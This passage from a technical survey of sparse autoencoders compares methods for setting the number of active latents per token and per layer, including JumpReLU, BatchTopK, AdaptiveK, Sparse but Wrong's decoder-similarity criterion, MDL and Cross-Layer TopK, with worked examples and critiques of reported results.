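JumpReLU also lets the number of active latents vary by token, using learned thresholds and a fixed penalty λ per active latent, but it sets no budget. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) solved a problem in training these thresholds. Moving a threshold from 2.00 to 2.01 changes nothing for a token unless its reading falls between those values. The slope of the loss with respect to the threshold is therefore zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent, which uses slopes to adjust parameters, can't learn the threshold from it.

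The average loss over many tokens does change smoothly, because there are always some tokens with readings near the threshold. Write $\pi_i(x)$ for the reading of latent *i*, $\theta_i$ for its threshold, $d_i$ for its decoder direction and $p_i$ for the probability density of its readings. The slope of the average loss is

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{\partial \theta_i} = \Big(\mathbb{E}\big[I_i(x) \,\big|\, \pi_i(x) = \theta_i\big] - \lambda\Big)\, p_i(\theta_i), \qquad I_i(x) = 2\theta_i\, d_i \cdot (x - \hat{x}) .$$

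The expected value of $I_i$ is the average amount by which the error would grow if this latent were turned off for tokens right at the threshold. Training lowers the threshold if that amount is more than λ, the penalty for using the latent, and raises it if the amount is less.

To estimate this slope from a batch, the method uses a straight-through estimator, an artificial slope that stands in for the true one when the computer works out the gradients. For the step function *H*, which is 1 when a latent is active and 0 otherwise, the artificial slope is

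$$\frac{\eth}{\eth \theta_i} H(\pi_i - \theta_i) = -\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\, K\!\left(\frac{\pi_i - \theta_i}{\varepsilon}\right),$$

where *K* is 1 within a window of width ε around the threshold and 0 outside it. The activation itself gets the same slope multiplied by $\theta_i$. Averaged over a batch, these artificial slopes give an estimate of the true slope of the average loss. If the window is too narrow, few tokens fall inside it and the estimate is noisy. If it is too wide, the estimate is biased. Rajamanoharan and colleagues settled on ε = 0.001, for activations with a mean squared length of 1. The penalty moves only the thresholds, while the encoder and decoder weights learn purely from the reconstruction error.

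When the directions are orthonormal, dropping a latent of strength θ adds θ² to the squared error, so every threshold settles where θ² = λ. The average number of active latents per token isn't fixed, so it changes with λ. In the two-token example, λ = 1.5 gives a threshold of about 1.22, with three latents on A and one on B, as under BatchTopK, for an average of 2. With λ = 0.2, the threshold is about 0.45 and the counts are four and two, for an average of 3. With λ = 30, the threshold is about 5.5 and the counts are three and zero, for an average of 1.5.

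Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested JumpReLU on Gemma 2 9B at layers 9, 20 and 31, with dictionaries of 131,072 latents. At a given average L0, it reconstructed activations at least as well as TopK and often slightly better, which they call a "mild improvement". Human raters found the two methods' latents about equally interpretable. JumpReLU not only lets the number of active latents vary by token but also uses a different loss function from TopK, so the variable count may not explain all of the improvement. Neither JumpReLU nor BatchTopK, which also varies the count, is clearly better than the other. Bussmann and colleagues found that BatchTopK did better on GPT-2 small. On Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK reconstructed activations better at every count, but it did less damage to the model's predictions than JumpReLU only at an average of 16 active latents.

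### Quotas for latents

Ayonrinde treats all these methods as ways of allocating a fixed number of active cells in a grid with one row per token and one column per latent. TopK allows *k* active cells in each row. Mutual Choice keeps the strongest cells in the whole grid, with no limit per row or column. It is essentially BatchTopK, which Bussmann and colleagues developed at the same time. Feature Choice limits each column instead, so each latent is active on a set number of tokens, those where its reading is highest.

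If the four strengths in the two-token example belong to the same four latents, in the order listed, the rules compare as follows.

| Rule | Kept on token A | Kept on token B | Discarded squared strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, two latents per token | 9, 8 | 5, 0.5 | 50.2 |
| BatchTopK or Mutual Choice, four in all | 9, 8, 7 | 5 | 1.45 |
| Feature Choice, one token per latent | 9, 8, 7, 1 | none | 25.45 |
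| Feature Choice, quotas of 2, 1, 1 and 0 | 9, 8, 7 | 5 | 1.45 |

Equal quotas do badly here because the first latent is useful on both tokens and the fourth on neither. In practice, too, some latents are useful far more often than others. Ayonrinde found that the firing rates in earlier public SAEs roughly follow a Zipf distribution, the pattern of word frequencies in English, and set the quota of the *i*-th most frequent latent in proportion to

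$$\frac{1}{(i + \beta)^{\alpha}}, \qquad \alpha \approx 1, \quad \beta \approx 6.8 .$$

The most frequent latent gets about 14 times the quota of the hundredth most frequent. When spliced into the model, SAEs with these quotas preserved over 10% more of its predictive performance than SAEs with equal quotas.

Feature Choice also prevents dead latents, because every latent has a quota to fill. In the full procedure, an SAE trains with Mutual Choice and can then be fine-tuned with Feature Choice. The drawback is that the quotas don't depend on what the batch contains. In a batch with no French text, a "French text" latent would still be active on the tokens where its reading was highest. Large batches reduce this problem, and for single texts Ayonrinde suggests a threshold, as with BatchTopK.

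### How much tokens differ

Ayonrinde trained these SAEs on layer 6 of GPT-2 small and plotted the number of active latents per token. The distribution has two peaks. Most tokens fall around the higher one, and the lower one, at about 10 latents, comes from the start token. Bussmann and colleagues also found a peak at the low end that came from the start token. They say this is because the start token's activations contain little information.

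The start token also shows why the number of active latents doesn't measure the number of concepts. As Ayonrinde points out, an ideal SAE would need one latent for it instead of ten. The token's vector never varies, so the other nine latents don't correspond to anything that varies in the model. The token's count is low because a constant vector is easy to learn, not because the model represents few concepts there. Any vector that came up that often would need few latents, however many concepts it held.

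The start token also accounts for very little of the budget. Bussmann and colleagues used sequences of up to 128 tokens. If TopK used 32 latents on the start token and BatchTopK used one, the other 127 tokens would each gain about a quarter of a latent on average. Most of BatchTopK's advantage must therefore come from differences among ordinary tokens. Lieberum and colleagues and Rajamanoharan and colleagues both left start tokens out of their evaluations of Google's SAEs, so this complication doesn't affect their evidence.

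A theoretical argument also supports variable counts. Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?*, consider data that lie on several curved surfaces of different dimensions. Describing a point takes five numbers on a five-dimensional surface and ten on a ten-dimensional one, so any fixed count is wrong for at least one of them. They propose VAEase, a variational autoencoder, whose encoder gives each latent a probability distribution instead of a single value. VAEase suppresses the latents whose distributions carry no information about the input. Lu and colleagues prove that, as the decoder's noise variance goes to zero, the best solutions use as many active latents on each surface as the surface has dimensions.

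Their experiments support variable counts less clearly. On synthetic data from four surfaces of dimensions 5, 5, 10 and 10, VAEase estimated 5, 5, 11 and 11. TopK with *k* = 10 estimated 10, 12, 18 and 19, because it used different latents at different points of the same surface. But TopK also failed on a simpler dataset of three four-dimensional surfaces, where it estimated 10, 10 and 7 with *k* = 4. Every point there needed the same number of latents, so the fixed count can't have been the problem. An SAE with an L1 penalty, whose count is free to vary, did no better than TopK on that dataset and much worse on the first.

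The results on a language model are similar. On activations from a small open Pythia model, VAEase had an error of 39.5 with an average of 22.5 active latents, while TopK had an error of 45.1 with 30. Lu and colleagues suspect that TopK did worse because its count is fixed. But an SAE with a logarithmic penalty, whose count also varies, needed 58.2 latents to match TopK's error. So VAEase's advantage seems to come more from its other differences from an ordinary SAE than from its variable count.

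### Setting the count from the complexity of the text

In all the methods so far, the count depends on how strongly the latents respond. In *AdaptiveK*, Yao, Zhang and Du (2025) instead set the count in advance from the complexity of the text. They had GPT-4.1-mini rate 250,000 passages from 0 to 10 on six scales, such as vocabulary, syntax and conceptual density, and combined the ratings into one score. They then took the language model's vector at the last token of each passage and fitted a linear probe, a weighted sum of the vector's entries, to predict the score. On Pythia-70M, the probe's predictions correlated at 0.72 with the ratings on 10,000 new passages. More flexible predictors did about as well (0.71 and 0.74).

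A sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, turns the predicted score *c* into a count:

$$k = k_{\min} + \frac{k_{\max} - k_{\min}}{1 + \exp\!\left(-s\left(\dfrac{c - c_{\min}}{c_{\max} - c_{\min}} - 0.5\right)\right)} .$$

The stated settings are a minimum of 20, a maximum of 320 and a steepness *s* of 6. A predicted score of 3.18 gives 95 latents, and a score of 9.19 gives 298. The SAE then applies TopK with that number as *k*. The SAE first trains with the probe frozen, then both train together in a final phase.

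In the paper's opening example, on Pythia-160M, the count rises from 103 to 394 as the text becomes more complex. The formula can't give 394 if the maximum is 320, so either this example used other settings or the figure is wrong.

Yao and colleagues report that AdaptiveK reconstructs better than seven other kinds of SAE, but they did not match the average number of latents. On Gemma 2 2B, AdaptiveK uses 214 latents on average, while the TopK and BatchTopK baselines use 20, 40, 80, 160, 320 or 640. They also report that AdaptiveK has lower error than TopK at every *k*. But with scores from 0 to 10, AdaptiveK's formula never gives more than about 306 latents, so TopK with 320 uses more latents on every text. If TopK still reconstructs worse, it can't be because it gives complex texts too few latents. Some other difference in training is probably responsible. Yao and colleagues trained all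 the SAEs on only 250,000 vectors, while Bussmann and colleagues used a billion tokens, and some kinds of SAE may learn better than others from so little data.

The paper's own variations also suggest that the improvement doesn't come from matching the count to complexity. If it did, a much stronger match should have made more difference. Changing the steepness from 2 to 12 on Gemma 2 2B widened the range of counts from 143–225 to 58–315 and raised the average from 188 to 232, but the variance explained was 73.8% at one setting and 74.2% at the other. One could test this directly by shuffling the counts among the texts, keeping the average the same, and seeing whether the error rises.

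### From complex text to more features

AdaptiveK is based on the idea that a complex text needs more active features, but the probe shows only that the model's vector contains a direction that tracks complexity. A direction is one feature. It could represent "this text is difficult" and be strongly active for a physics paper and inactive for a nursery rhyme, with the same number of other features active in both.

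The score also describes a whole passage, while L0 describes one token. A dense legal paragraph is full of commas and "the"s, and some easy paragraphs contain a surname that activates dozens of latents. Yao and colleagues trained on the last token of each passage, which could be either kind of token. They also checked other positions on Gemma 2 9B. The probe gave 267 latents at the tenth token and 290 at the thousandth, and reconstruction quality was similar throughout. This shows that the method works at those positions, but not that the tokens there needed that many latents. Similarly, their plots of count against complexity rise almost in a straight line because the formula sets the count from the predicted complexity.

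Text that is hard for a dictionary may not seem complex to a reader. Lieberum and colleagues spliced their SAEs into Gemma and tested it on several kinds of text. The SAEs damaged the model's predictions least on a set of mathematics problems and most on multilingual proceedings of the European Parliament. They suggest this is because the mathematics is formulaic and the SAEs had trained mostly on English. The mathematics might well get a higher complexity rating than the proceedings.

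The inference could be tested with a BatchTopK or JumpReLU SAE, whose latent counts don't depend on anyone's rating. If complex passages have more active features, these SAEs should use more latents per token on them, after controlling for token frequency in the training data. The test would need to cover several layers, since a difficult text might activate more features in the middle of a model than near its input.

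### What follows for depth

Letting the number of active features vary by token does not determine how it should vary by layer. A researcher who trains a separate BatchTopK SAE at each layer still chooses the average for each one. The method works the same way whether that average is *k* = 40 at every layer or rises from 20 at layer 5 to 80 at layer 20. Mutual Choice and Feature Choice also fix each layer's total in advance. Bussmann and colleagues and Ayonrinde each tested one layer per model, so their results concern only differences between tokens. A shared budget pools latents over layers in the same way as over tokens.

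AdaptiveK flattens the profile in a different way, because the probe at each layer predicts the same rating of the same text. Yao and colleagues describe the layers in their main experiments only as "selected layers", but they also trained AdaptiveK on every layer of Pythia-160M and on six layers of Gemma 2 2B. With the same minimum and maximum count at every layer, a passage gets a similar count at each one, whatever the layer represents. The remaining differences reflect how well each probe works. On Gemma 2 2B, the probe's correlation with the rating rose from 0.77 at layer 4 to 0.81 at layer 22, so later probes can separate simple from complex passages slightly better and spread the counts slightly more.

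A sparsity penalty lets the average number of active features vary with depth, as when every layer has the same penalty. *D-Scope* (2026), which applies SAEs to an image generator instead of a language model, gives an example. Its JumpReLU SAEs have an average L0 of 51 at layer 2, 94 at layer 8, 63 at layer 14, 112 at layer 20 and 118 at layer 26. But subtracting the average activation before training raised the JumpReLU L0 at layer 2 from 51 to 111, a change almost as large as the difference between layers 2 and 26.

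The learned thresholds also vary with depth. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) plots them for the Gemma Scope SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and observes that they seem to increase from layer to layer. The increase may only reflect longer activation vectors. The released thresholds include the layer's scaling constant *C*, so in the orthonormal case a threshold of √λ becomes *C*√λ, which grows with *C* even if λ and the counts stay the same.

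Some penalties hold the average in place, like the quadratic one that McDougall and colleagues used for Gemma Scope 2. Rajamanoharan and colleagues had already trained JumpReLU SAEs with a similar penalty, and the final counts came close to their targets. As both papers write it, the penalty applies to each token's own count, *N*, and its average over tokens is proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(N - L_0^\star)^2\big] = \big(\mathbb{E}[N] - L_0^\star\big)^2 + \text{Var}(N) .$$

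The second term penalises differences between tokens, which a variable count is meant to allow. In the two-token example with a flat penalty of 1 per latent, token B is best described by one latent, because a second would reduce the error by only 0.25. With Gemma Scope 2's formula, a target of 2 and λ = 1, using only one latent on B incurs a penalty of 1, so two latents are better. The formula therefore pushes the tokens within a layer partway back towards TopK, as well as holding each layer to its target.

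## The case for finding the correct count at each layer

Every method so far requires someone to choose a layer's average count, either directly or through a penalty. *Sparse but Wrong* (David Chanin and Adrià Garriga-Alonso, 2025; ICML 2026) argues that this count has a correct value, and that an SAE trained with the wrong value learns latents that no longer match single concepts. If the correct value differs between layers, the setting should too.

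### Dictionaries with a known answer

The smallest test on synthetic data has five features and a true L0 of 2. Even an SAE with an L0 of 1.8 learned latents that mixed correlated features.

The main test uses 50 orthogonal features in a 100-dimensional space. The most frequent feature is active on about a third of the samples and the rarest on one in twenty. Their activity is correlated, and the true L0 is 11. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK SAEs, which fix only the average number of active latents, at L0s of 5, 11 and 18. At 11, the SAE learned the features exactly. At 18, many latents were still correct, but others mixed several features. At 5, every latent was wrong to some degree, and those for frequent features had the largest errors.

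They then took the correct dictionary from the SAE trained at an L0 of 11 and let it use only five latents per sample. Its mean squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the SAE trained at an L0 of 5. Training minimises this error, so at a low L0 it moves the SAE away from the correct dictionary. So if one kind of SAE has a lower error than another at the same L0, which is usually taken as evidence that it is better, it may only be mixing features more effectively.

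Starting with L0 too low also causes errors that persist after L0 is corrected. In one run, they raised L0 steadily from 2 to 11 over the first 25,000 training steps, then trained for 5,000 more steps at 11. The SAE still had many wrong latents at the end. When they instead lowered L0 from 20 to 11 on the same schedule, the SAE learned the correct features. They attribute this to the mixed latents being in a local minimum, a state that any small change makes worse, so training can't easily leave it.

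### Why a low L0 rewards mixing

*Sparse but Wrong* gives a worked example with two features, which we can call "French text" and "accented letter". Each has strength 1 when active. Only "French text" is active on 40% of tokens, both are active on another 40%, and neither is active on the remaining 20%. The SAE has one latent for each feature but can use only one latent per token.

With the correct dictionary, the SAE reconstructs the tokens without an accent perfectly. On the tokens with both features it has to leave one out, for an error of 1, so the average error is 0.4. If the "French text" latent is tilted so that its direction is six parts French to four parts accent, the error on tokens without an accent rises from 0 to 0.31, but the error on tokens with both falls from 1 to 0.08. The average drops to 0.15, although the latent no longer represents a single concept.

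This is called hedging. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) first described it in SAEs with fewer latents than there are features, where some features have no latent. Here the missing feature does have a latent, but the limit on active latents keeps the SAE from activating it. In both cases, the missing feature leaks into the latents that are active alongside it.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove two theorems about this. Both assume features at right angles, an encoder and decoder that share their directions, no bias terms and a fixed number *K* of active latents per token. In the first theorem, which covers the example's case of two features, two latents and *K* = 1, the SAE with the lowest error mixes the features.

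The second theorem covers any number of features. Take a perfect dictionary and tilt latent *i* by a small amount ε towards feature *j*. On tokens where both features are active but latent *j* misses the cut, the tilt recovers a little of feature *j*, and the error falls in proportion to ε. On other tokens the tilt does harm, but only in proportion to ε², which is negligible when ε is small. The slope of the average error at the perfect dictionary is therefore

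$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{d\varepsilon}\bigg|_{\varepsilon=0} = -2\,P(A)\;\mathbb{E}\big[m_i m_j \mid A\big],$$

where *A* is the event that latent *i* is active while feature *j* is present without its latent, and $m_i$ and $m_j$ are the strengths of the two features. The slope is negative whenever *A* can happen. The perfect dictionary is then not even a local minimum, and training moves away from it.

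A single token with more than *K* active features is enough to meet the condition. With TopK, that can happen even when *K* equals the true L0, because the true L0 is an average and some tokens have more active features than that. BatchTopK can assign more latents to those tokens, which is presumably why it could learn all 50 features at an average of exactly 11. So the case for a correct average count partly depends on letting the count vary between tokens.

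The theorems don't explain everything in the experiments. They need only that features sometimes occur together, whether or not they are correlated, and the mixing they predict is always positive. The SAEs also learned negative mixtures, in which a latent contains a negative amount of a feature that tends to be absent when the latent is active. A remark in the paper says that the slope changes sign for such features, but it can't, because the strengths are positive. The decoder's bias, which the theorems leave out, is a likelier reason. If latent *j* is never active, the bias can supply the average amount of feature *j*, and latent *i* only has to correct for departures from that average. When all strengths are 1, the best amount of feature *j* to mix into latent *i* is

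$$P(j \text{ active} \mid i \text{ active}) - P(j \text{ active} \mid i \text{ inactive}),$$

which is positive for features that tend to occur together, negative for features that tend to exclude each other, and zero for independent ones.

When L0 is too high, by contrast, the SAE can activate more latents than it needs, so many different dictionaries can reconstruct the data perfectly, and training may settle on any of them. *l0 is not a neutral hyperparameter*, a forum post about a smaller synthetic model with 20 features and a true L0 of 5, shows both kinds of failure. At an L0 of 4, the SAE mixed one feature into all the other latents, and the latents for frequent features broke first. At 6, some latents were slightly off, with no systematic pattern. At 8, most were badly wrong, and the latents for rare features were worse than those for frequent features.

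The post also suggests training on the sum of the errors at two L0s, one below the true L0 and one above it, when the exact value is unknown. With L0s of 4 and 8, some hedging remained when the errors had equal weight, but the SAE recovered all the features when the error at 8 had 20 times as much weight. This method requires only a range that contains the true L0, but the researcher must also choose the weight.

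### Decoder similarity

For a language model nobody knows the true features, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso need a sign of mixing that they can read from the SAE itself. They use the average overlap between its decoder directions. For *h* latents with directions $d_1, \dots, d_h$, it is

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{1}{\binom{h}{2}} \sum_{i<j} \big|\cos(d_i, d_j)\big| ,$$

where the cosine is 0 for directions at right angles and 1 for identical ones.

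If each latent matches one feature, and the features are nearly at right angles, the average, $c_{\text{dec}}$, is close to zero. If many latents contain part of the same frequent feature, they overlap. Suppose latent *i* mixes its own feature $f_i$ with a shared feature *g*, so that $d_i = \sqrt{1-\gamma_i^2}\, f_i + \gamma_i\, g$. The cosine between two such latents is $\gamma_i \gamma_j$, so this mixing raises the average. Since latents mix features both when L0 is too low and when it is too high, $c_{\text{dec}}$ should be lowest at the true L0. In the synthetic model with 50 features, it was lowest at an L0 of 11.

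In a real model, the overlaps from superposition add noise. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the width of Gemma 2 2B, typically have a cosine of about 0.02. If two latents each contain a tenth of a shared feature ($\gamma = 0.1$), that adds only 0.01 to their cosine. The measure can still detect this because it averages over about half a billion pairs in an SAE with 32,000 latents, but light mixing will raise it only slightly.

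### Results on Gemma and Llama

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with about 32,000 latents at many L0s on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. They compared decoder similarity with sparse probing, which tests how well a handful of latents predict a labelled concept.

| Model and layer | Kind of SAE | L0 that the measure points to |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 5 | BatchTopK | about 200 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | BatchTopK | 200–250 |
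| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | JumpReLU | 250–300 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, layer 7 | BatchTopK | about 200 |

Sparse probing with BatchTopK SAEs also worked best near an L0 of 200. This agreement matters because sparse probing uses labelled text, while the other measure uses only the decoder's geometry.

The estimates are rough, however. At layer 5, the curve has no sharp minimum: it falls steeply up to an L0 of about 200 and then stays nearly flat over a long range. The estimate therefore comes from the elbow, the point where the steep part ends. Locating the elbow takes some judgement, though here the probing results were available as a guide. The evidence that an L0 of 20 or 50 is too low is much stronger than the evidence for choosing 200 over 300.

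Even so, the result is evidence against most published dictionaries, because most of the public SAEs in the paper's survey have an L0 below 100. If the correct L0 at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B is over 200, Bussmann and colleagues compared BatchTopK with TopK at that layer only at L0s where a lower error can come from more mixing. At each of layers 5 and 12, only the densest of Gemma Scope's SAEs with about 65,000 latents has an L0 above 200.

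### What the correct value depends on

The correct L0 depends on the SAE's width as well as on the model. In another synthetic experiment, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used a narrower SAE, and the correct L0 fell from 11 to 7.6 on the same data. An SAE that has no latents for some features should have a lower L0. SAEs for language models probably always have fewer latents than the model has features, so a correct L0 of about 200 for 32,000 latents doesn't mean that the model has about 200 active features per token. It could have many more, with the SAE covering only the more frequent ones.

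It is also unclear whether a single correct L0 exists when the data are more realistic. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a synthetic model with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, a true L0 of 34, and features arranged in hierarchies, like "dog" under "animal". They trained SAEs with 4,096 latents at L0s from 15 to 45. No kind of SAE recovered the features perfectly. Changing L0 traded precision (how often a latent is right when it is active) against recall (how many of a feature's occurrences the latent detects). The best L0 therefore depends on which kind of mistake matters more.

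*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four kinds of SAE on one benchmark at two settings, 20 and 100. The score is the average cosine similarity between each true feature and its closest latent.

| Kind of SAE | Score at 20 | Score at 100 |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| BatchTopK | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| JumpReLU | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Matryoshka | 0.31 | 0.38 |

In all four cases, an L0 almost three times the true value of 34 gave better features than one about 40% below it. This fits the claim that setting L0 too low is worse than setting it too high, but two settings aren't enough to show whether 34 would have been better than either. TopK also beat BatchTopK at both settings, which the second theorem doesn't predict.

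### Different counts at different depths

If the correct L0 varies with depth, then using the same L0 at every layer produces bad latents at some layers. A researcher would have to find the correct L0 for each layer separately, and the resulting pattern across layers would at least partly reflect the model.

The results so far don't show that the correct count varies with depth. It was similar at layers 5 and 12 of Gemma 2 2B. *Sparse but Wrong* also plots decoder similarity and probing scores for layer 20 but doesn't give a best count for that layer. The experiments did not include the first and last few layers, where the activity is probably most unusual. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say they tested only a few layers because of cost, and an early version of the paper lists the effect of depth as a question for future work.

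The similar values don't rule out a modest difference between layers either. Gemma Scope's SAEs, which seem to have the same penalty at each rank, have 25–40% more active latents at layer 12 than at layer 5. Estimates of "about 200" and "200–250" are consistent both with no change and with a 25% rise from 200 to 250, so the method as it stands is too coarse to decide between an equal count and an equal penalty. It could detect only a large difference, such as a layer with a correct L0 of 50 or 1,000.

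Sweeping L0 at every layer would take a lot of compute. For layer 12, the first version of the study trained SAEs at L0 values from 10 to 250 in steps of 10, and more at wider intervals up to 2,500, each on 500 million tokens. Repeating only the runs up to 250 at all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B would take 650 SAEs and 325 billion tokens.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso have tried to avoid the sweep by adjusting L0 during training. Their procedure changes L0 slightly, waits 100 steps, checks whether decoder similarity has gone up or down, and moves L0 accordingly. L0 has to start high and fall slowly, because training at too low an L0 may permanently damage the latents. But decoder similarity is nearly flat just above the correct L0 and responds to changes only after a delay, so the procedure easily overshoots. It works very well on synthetic data but needs so much tuning on language models that it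 is of limited use there.

### Too high and too low at once

A layer may not have one correct L0, even in principle. An earlier version of *Sparse but Wrong* projected the model's vectors at layer 12 onto each latent's direction. For a latent that matches one rare concept, this projection should be near zero on most tokens. At L0s of 10 and 2,000, the projections were widely spread, a sign that latents were mixing concepts. At 200, they were concentrated near zero. At 750, most were even more concentrated, but a second group of large projections had appeared. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that some latents had become purer while others had begun to mix concepts, and that an L0 of 750 was therefore too high for some and still too low for others.

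BatchTopK is prone to this because it applies the same threshold to every latent. Suppose one latent has a value of about 5 before thresholding when its feature is present, and up to 2 from interference when it is absent. A weaker latent has a value of 1.5 when its feature is present and up to 0.5 when it is absent. With a shared threshold of 1, the first latent is active on some tokens where its feature is absent. With a shared threshold of 3, the second latent is never active. With separate thresholds of 3 and 1, each latent is active only when its feature is present.

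JumpReLU has a separate threshold for each latent, and at high L0s it did much better than BatchTopK on sparse probing. Its thresholds also varied more across latents as L0 rose, as expected if they were adapting to different features. Part of the advantage may again come from its different loss, which in this version trains the thresholds together with the other weights.

If each latent has its own correct firing rate, the correct L0 for a layer is the sum of those rates. L0 would then result from training rather than being set in advance, and any difference in L0 between two layers would come from their features. JumpReLU doesn't quite achieve this, because the researcher still chooses a penalty or target that raises or lowers all the rates together.

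### The shortest description

Other researchers have proposed different criteria for the right L0. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat an SAE as a code for sending a model's vectors to someone else, and prefer the SAE that needs the fewest bits at a given accuracy. This is the minimum description length principle (MDL), a formal version of Occam's razor. If a dictionary has *D* latents and each strength takes *B* bits, the length of one token's description is at most about

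$$DL \approx L_0\,(B + \log_2 D),$$

since the sender has to give both the identity and the strength of each active latent. Lowering L0 shortens the list, but keeping the same accuracy then requires a wider dictionary, which makes each entry longer. Somewhere between the extremes there is a shortest description.

For a public GPT-2 SAE with 25,000 latents, an L0 of 65 and 7 bits per strength, the formula gives 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 numbers of the raw vector at 7 bits each takes 5,376 bits. A dictionary with one latent for every possible text of 128 tokens would have an L0 of 1. Ayonrinde and colleagues calculate that it would need 13,993 bits, but they multiply the two terms in the bracket instead of adding them. Adding them gives about 2,006 bits, so the ordinary SAE still needs the fewest bits, but by a much smaller margin. The comparison also favors the SAE because it is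 less accurate than the other two methods, which reproduce the vector almost exactly.

To choose an SAE, they set a tolerance for the error and train SAEs of different widths and L0s that all meet it. They round the strengths as coarsely as the tolerance allows, compute each SAE's description length from how often each value occurs, and pick the SAE with the shortest description. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, that SAE had latents for pen strokes. Sparser SAEs had latents that resembled whole digits, and denser ones had latents for small fragments.

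Results on handwritten digits may not carry over to a language model, and the method needs a sweep, as decoder similarity does. It also requires choosing a tolerance instead of an L0. Using the same tolerance for reconstruction error at every layer would have the same weakness as using the same FVU, since equal errors can damage the model's predictions by different amounts. Ayonrinde and colleagues also allow a tolerance for that damage, which would be a better basis for comparing layers.

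The shortest description doesn't always use the true features, either. Suppose two features are each active on 10% of tokens. An SAE can have one latent for each, or three latents that are never active together: one for the first feature alone, one for the second alone, and one for both. If we ignore activation strengths, the first option takes 0.94 bits per token. The second takes 0.95 bits if the features are independent, so separate latents give the shorter description. But if the features occur together on 8% of tokens, the second option takes only 0.69 bits, and the MDL principle selects the combined latent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso would count that latent as a mixture of two features.

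### Matching the length of the vector

Lee, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality*, choose the count for each token from the length of its vector. If the features' directions are at right angles and have length 1, the squared strengths of the active features must add up to the squared length of the vector, by Pythagoras's theorem. Their rule, top-AFA (for approximate feature activation), therefore sorts the latents by strength and keeps adding them until the total comes as close as possible to the vector's length. A term in the loss also penalises any remaining difference:

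$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AFA}} = \big(\lVert f \rVert_2 - \lVert z \rVert_2\big)^2 ,$$

where *z* is the model's vector and *f* the list of strengths.

The vector for the *fromage* token has a length of 3.776, and its three strongest latents have a combined length of 3.771. Adding the "legal contract" latent would bring the combined length to 3.790, which is further from 3.776, so the rule stops at three without anyone having to choose *k*.

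Real directions are not at right angles, and Lee and colleagues prove a bound on how much this matters. If no two directions have a cosine above ε, and there are *h* latents, then

$$\frac{\lVert z \rVert_2^2}{1 + \varepsilon(h-1)} \;\le\; \lVert f \rVert_2^2 \;\le\; \frac{\lVert z \rVert_2^2}{1 - \varepsilon(h-1)} .$$

The upper bound only makes sense if ε(*h* − 1) is below 1. Their SAEs for GPT-2 small have 12,288 latents, so ε would have to be under 0.0001. But their estimate of the overlap that 768 dimensions permit gives an ε of about 0.5, and they find that trained SAEs often exceed it. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that the two lengths are close at realistic sizes.

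The resulting counts are also very high. With the recommended weight of 1/32 on the extra loss term, the average L0 in GPT-2 small was 2,037 at layer 6, 2,067 at layer 7 and 2,104 at layer 8, while the vector has 768 entries. At 7 bits each, the strengths alone would take 14,727 bits at layer 8, nearly three times as many as the raw vector, so this is not compression by the MDL criterion. The reconstruction is nearly perfect, but at layer 6 BatchTopK did almost exactly as well with 1,024 active latents.

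The rule doesn't remove the need to choose a sparsity level either, because the weight on the loss term now controls it. At layer 6, L0 ranged from 315 to 2,344 as Lee and colleagues raised the weight from 1/128 to 1/16. At the recommended weight, L0 rose by about 3% from layer 6 to layer 8, far less than it changed with the weight.

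## The case for sharing one budget across layers

Searching for the right count at every layer takes a lot of compute. A researcher can avoid the search by fixing one total for the whole model and letting the layers compete for it on each token. This lets the counts differ between layers without anyone choosing them. Zhuo and colleagues, most of them at ByteDance, published one such method, Cross-Layer TopK, in November 2026. They tested it with CLTs on Qwen3-8B-Base, an open 36-layer model from Alibaba. Each CLT has 32,768 latents per layer, and 360 latents in total are active on each token, an average of ten per layer.

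### Ranking latents from different layers

For each token, Cross-Layer TopK ranks about 1.18 million latents in a single list. Their raw readings are a poor basis for comparison, because a latent that reads at layer 1 can write to 36 MLP outputs and one that reads at layer 36 can write to only one. Zhuo and colleagues therefore multiply each reading by the length of everything the latent writes:

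$$s_i^l = \max(z_i^l, 0)\cdot \big\lVert [\,w_i^{l\to l};\; w_i^{l\to l+1};\; \dots;\; w_i^{l\to L}\,] \big\rVert_2 .$$

Here $z_i^l$ is the value of latent $i$ at layer $l$ before selection, and $w_i^{l\to l'}$ is the vector it writes to the MLP output at layer $l'$. The double bars give the length of the vector formed by concatenating the latent's write vectors. The rule keeps the 360 latents with the highest scores, whichever layer they read from, and sets the rest to zero. The score is used only to choose the latents, so each one kept has $z_i^l$ as its activation.

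In an invented example, a CLT has three layers and one place left in the budget. Latent A reads at layer 1 with an activation of 2 and writes a vector of length 1 to each of the three outputs, so its score is $2\sqrt{3} \approx 3.46$. Latent B reads at layer 3 with an activation of 3 and writes one vector of length 1, so its score is 3. A gets the place although its activation is lower. If neither latent's output overlaps with anything else, leaving out A would add 12 to the summed squared error and leaving out B would add 9, so keeping A is the better choice. When directions overlap, the rule can pick the wrong latent, as BatchTopK can.

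Training minimises the error summed over all layers, plus a small term against dead latents:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{l=1}^{L} \lVert y^l - \hat{y}^l \rVert_2^2 + \tfrac{1}{32}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}} .$$

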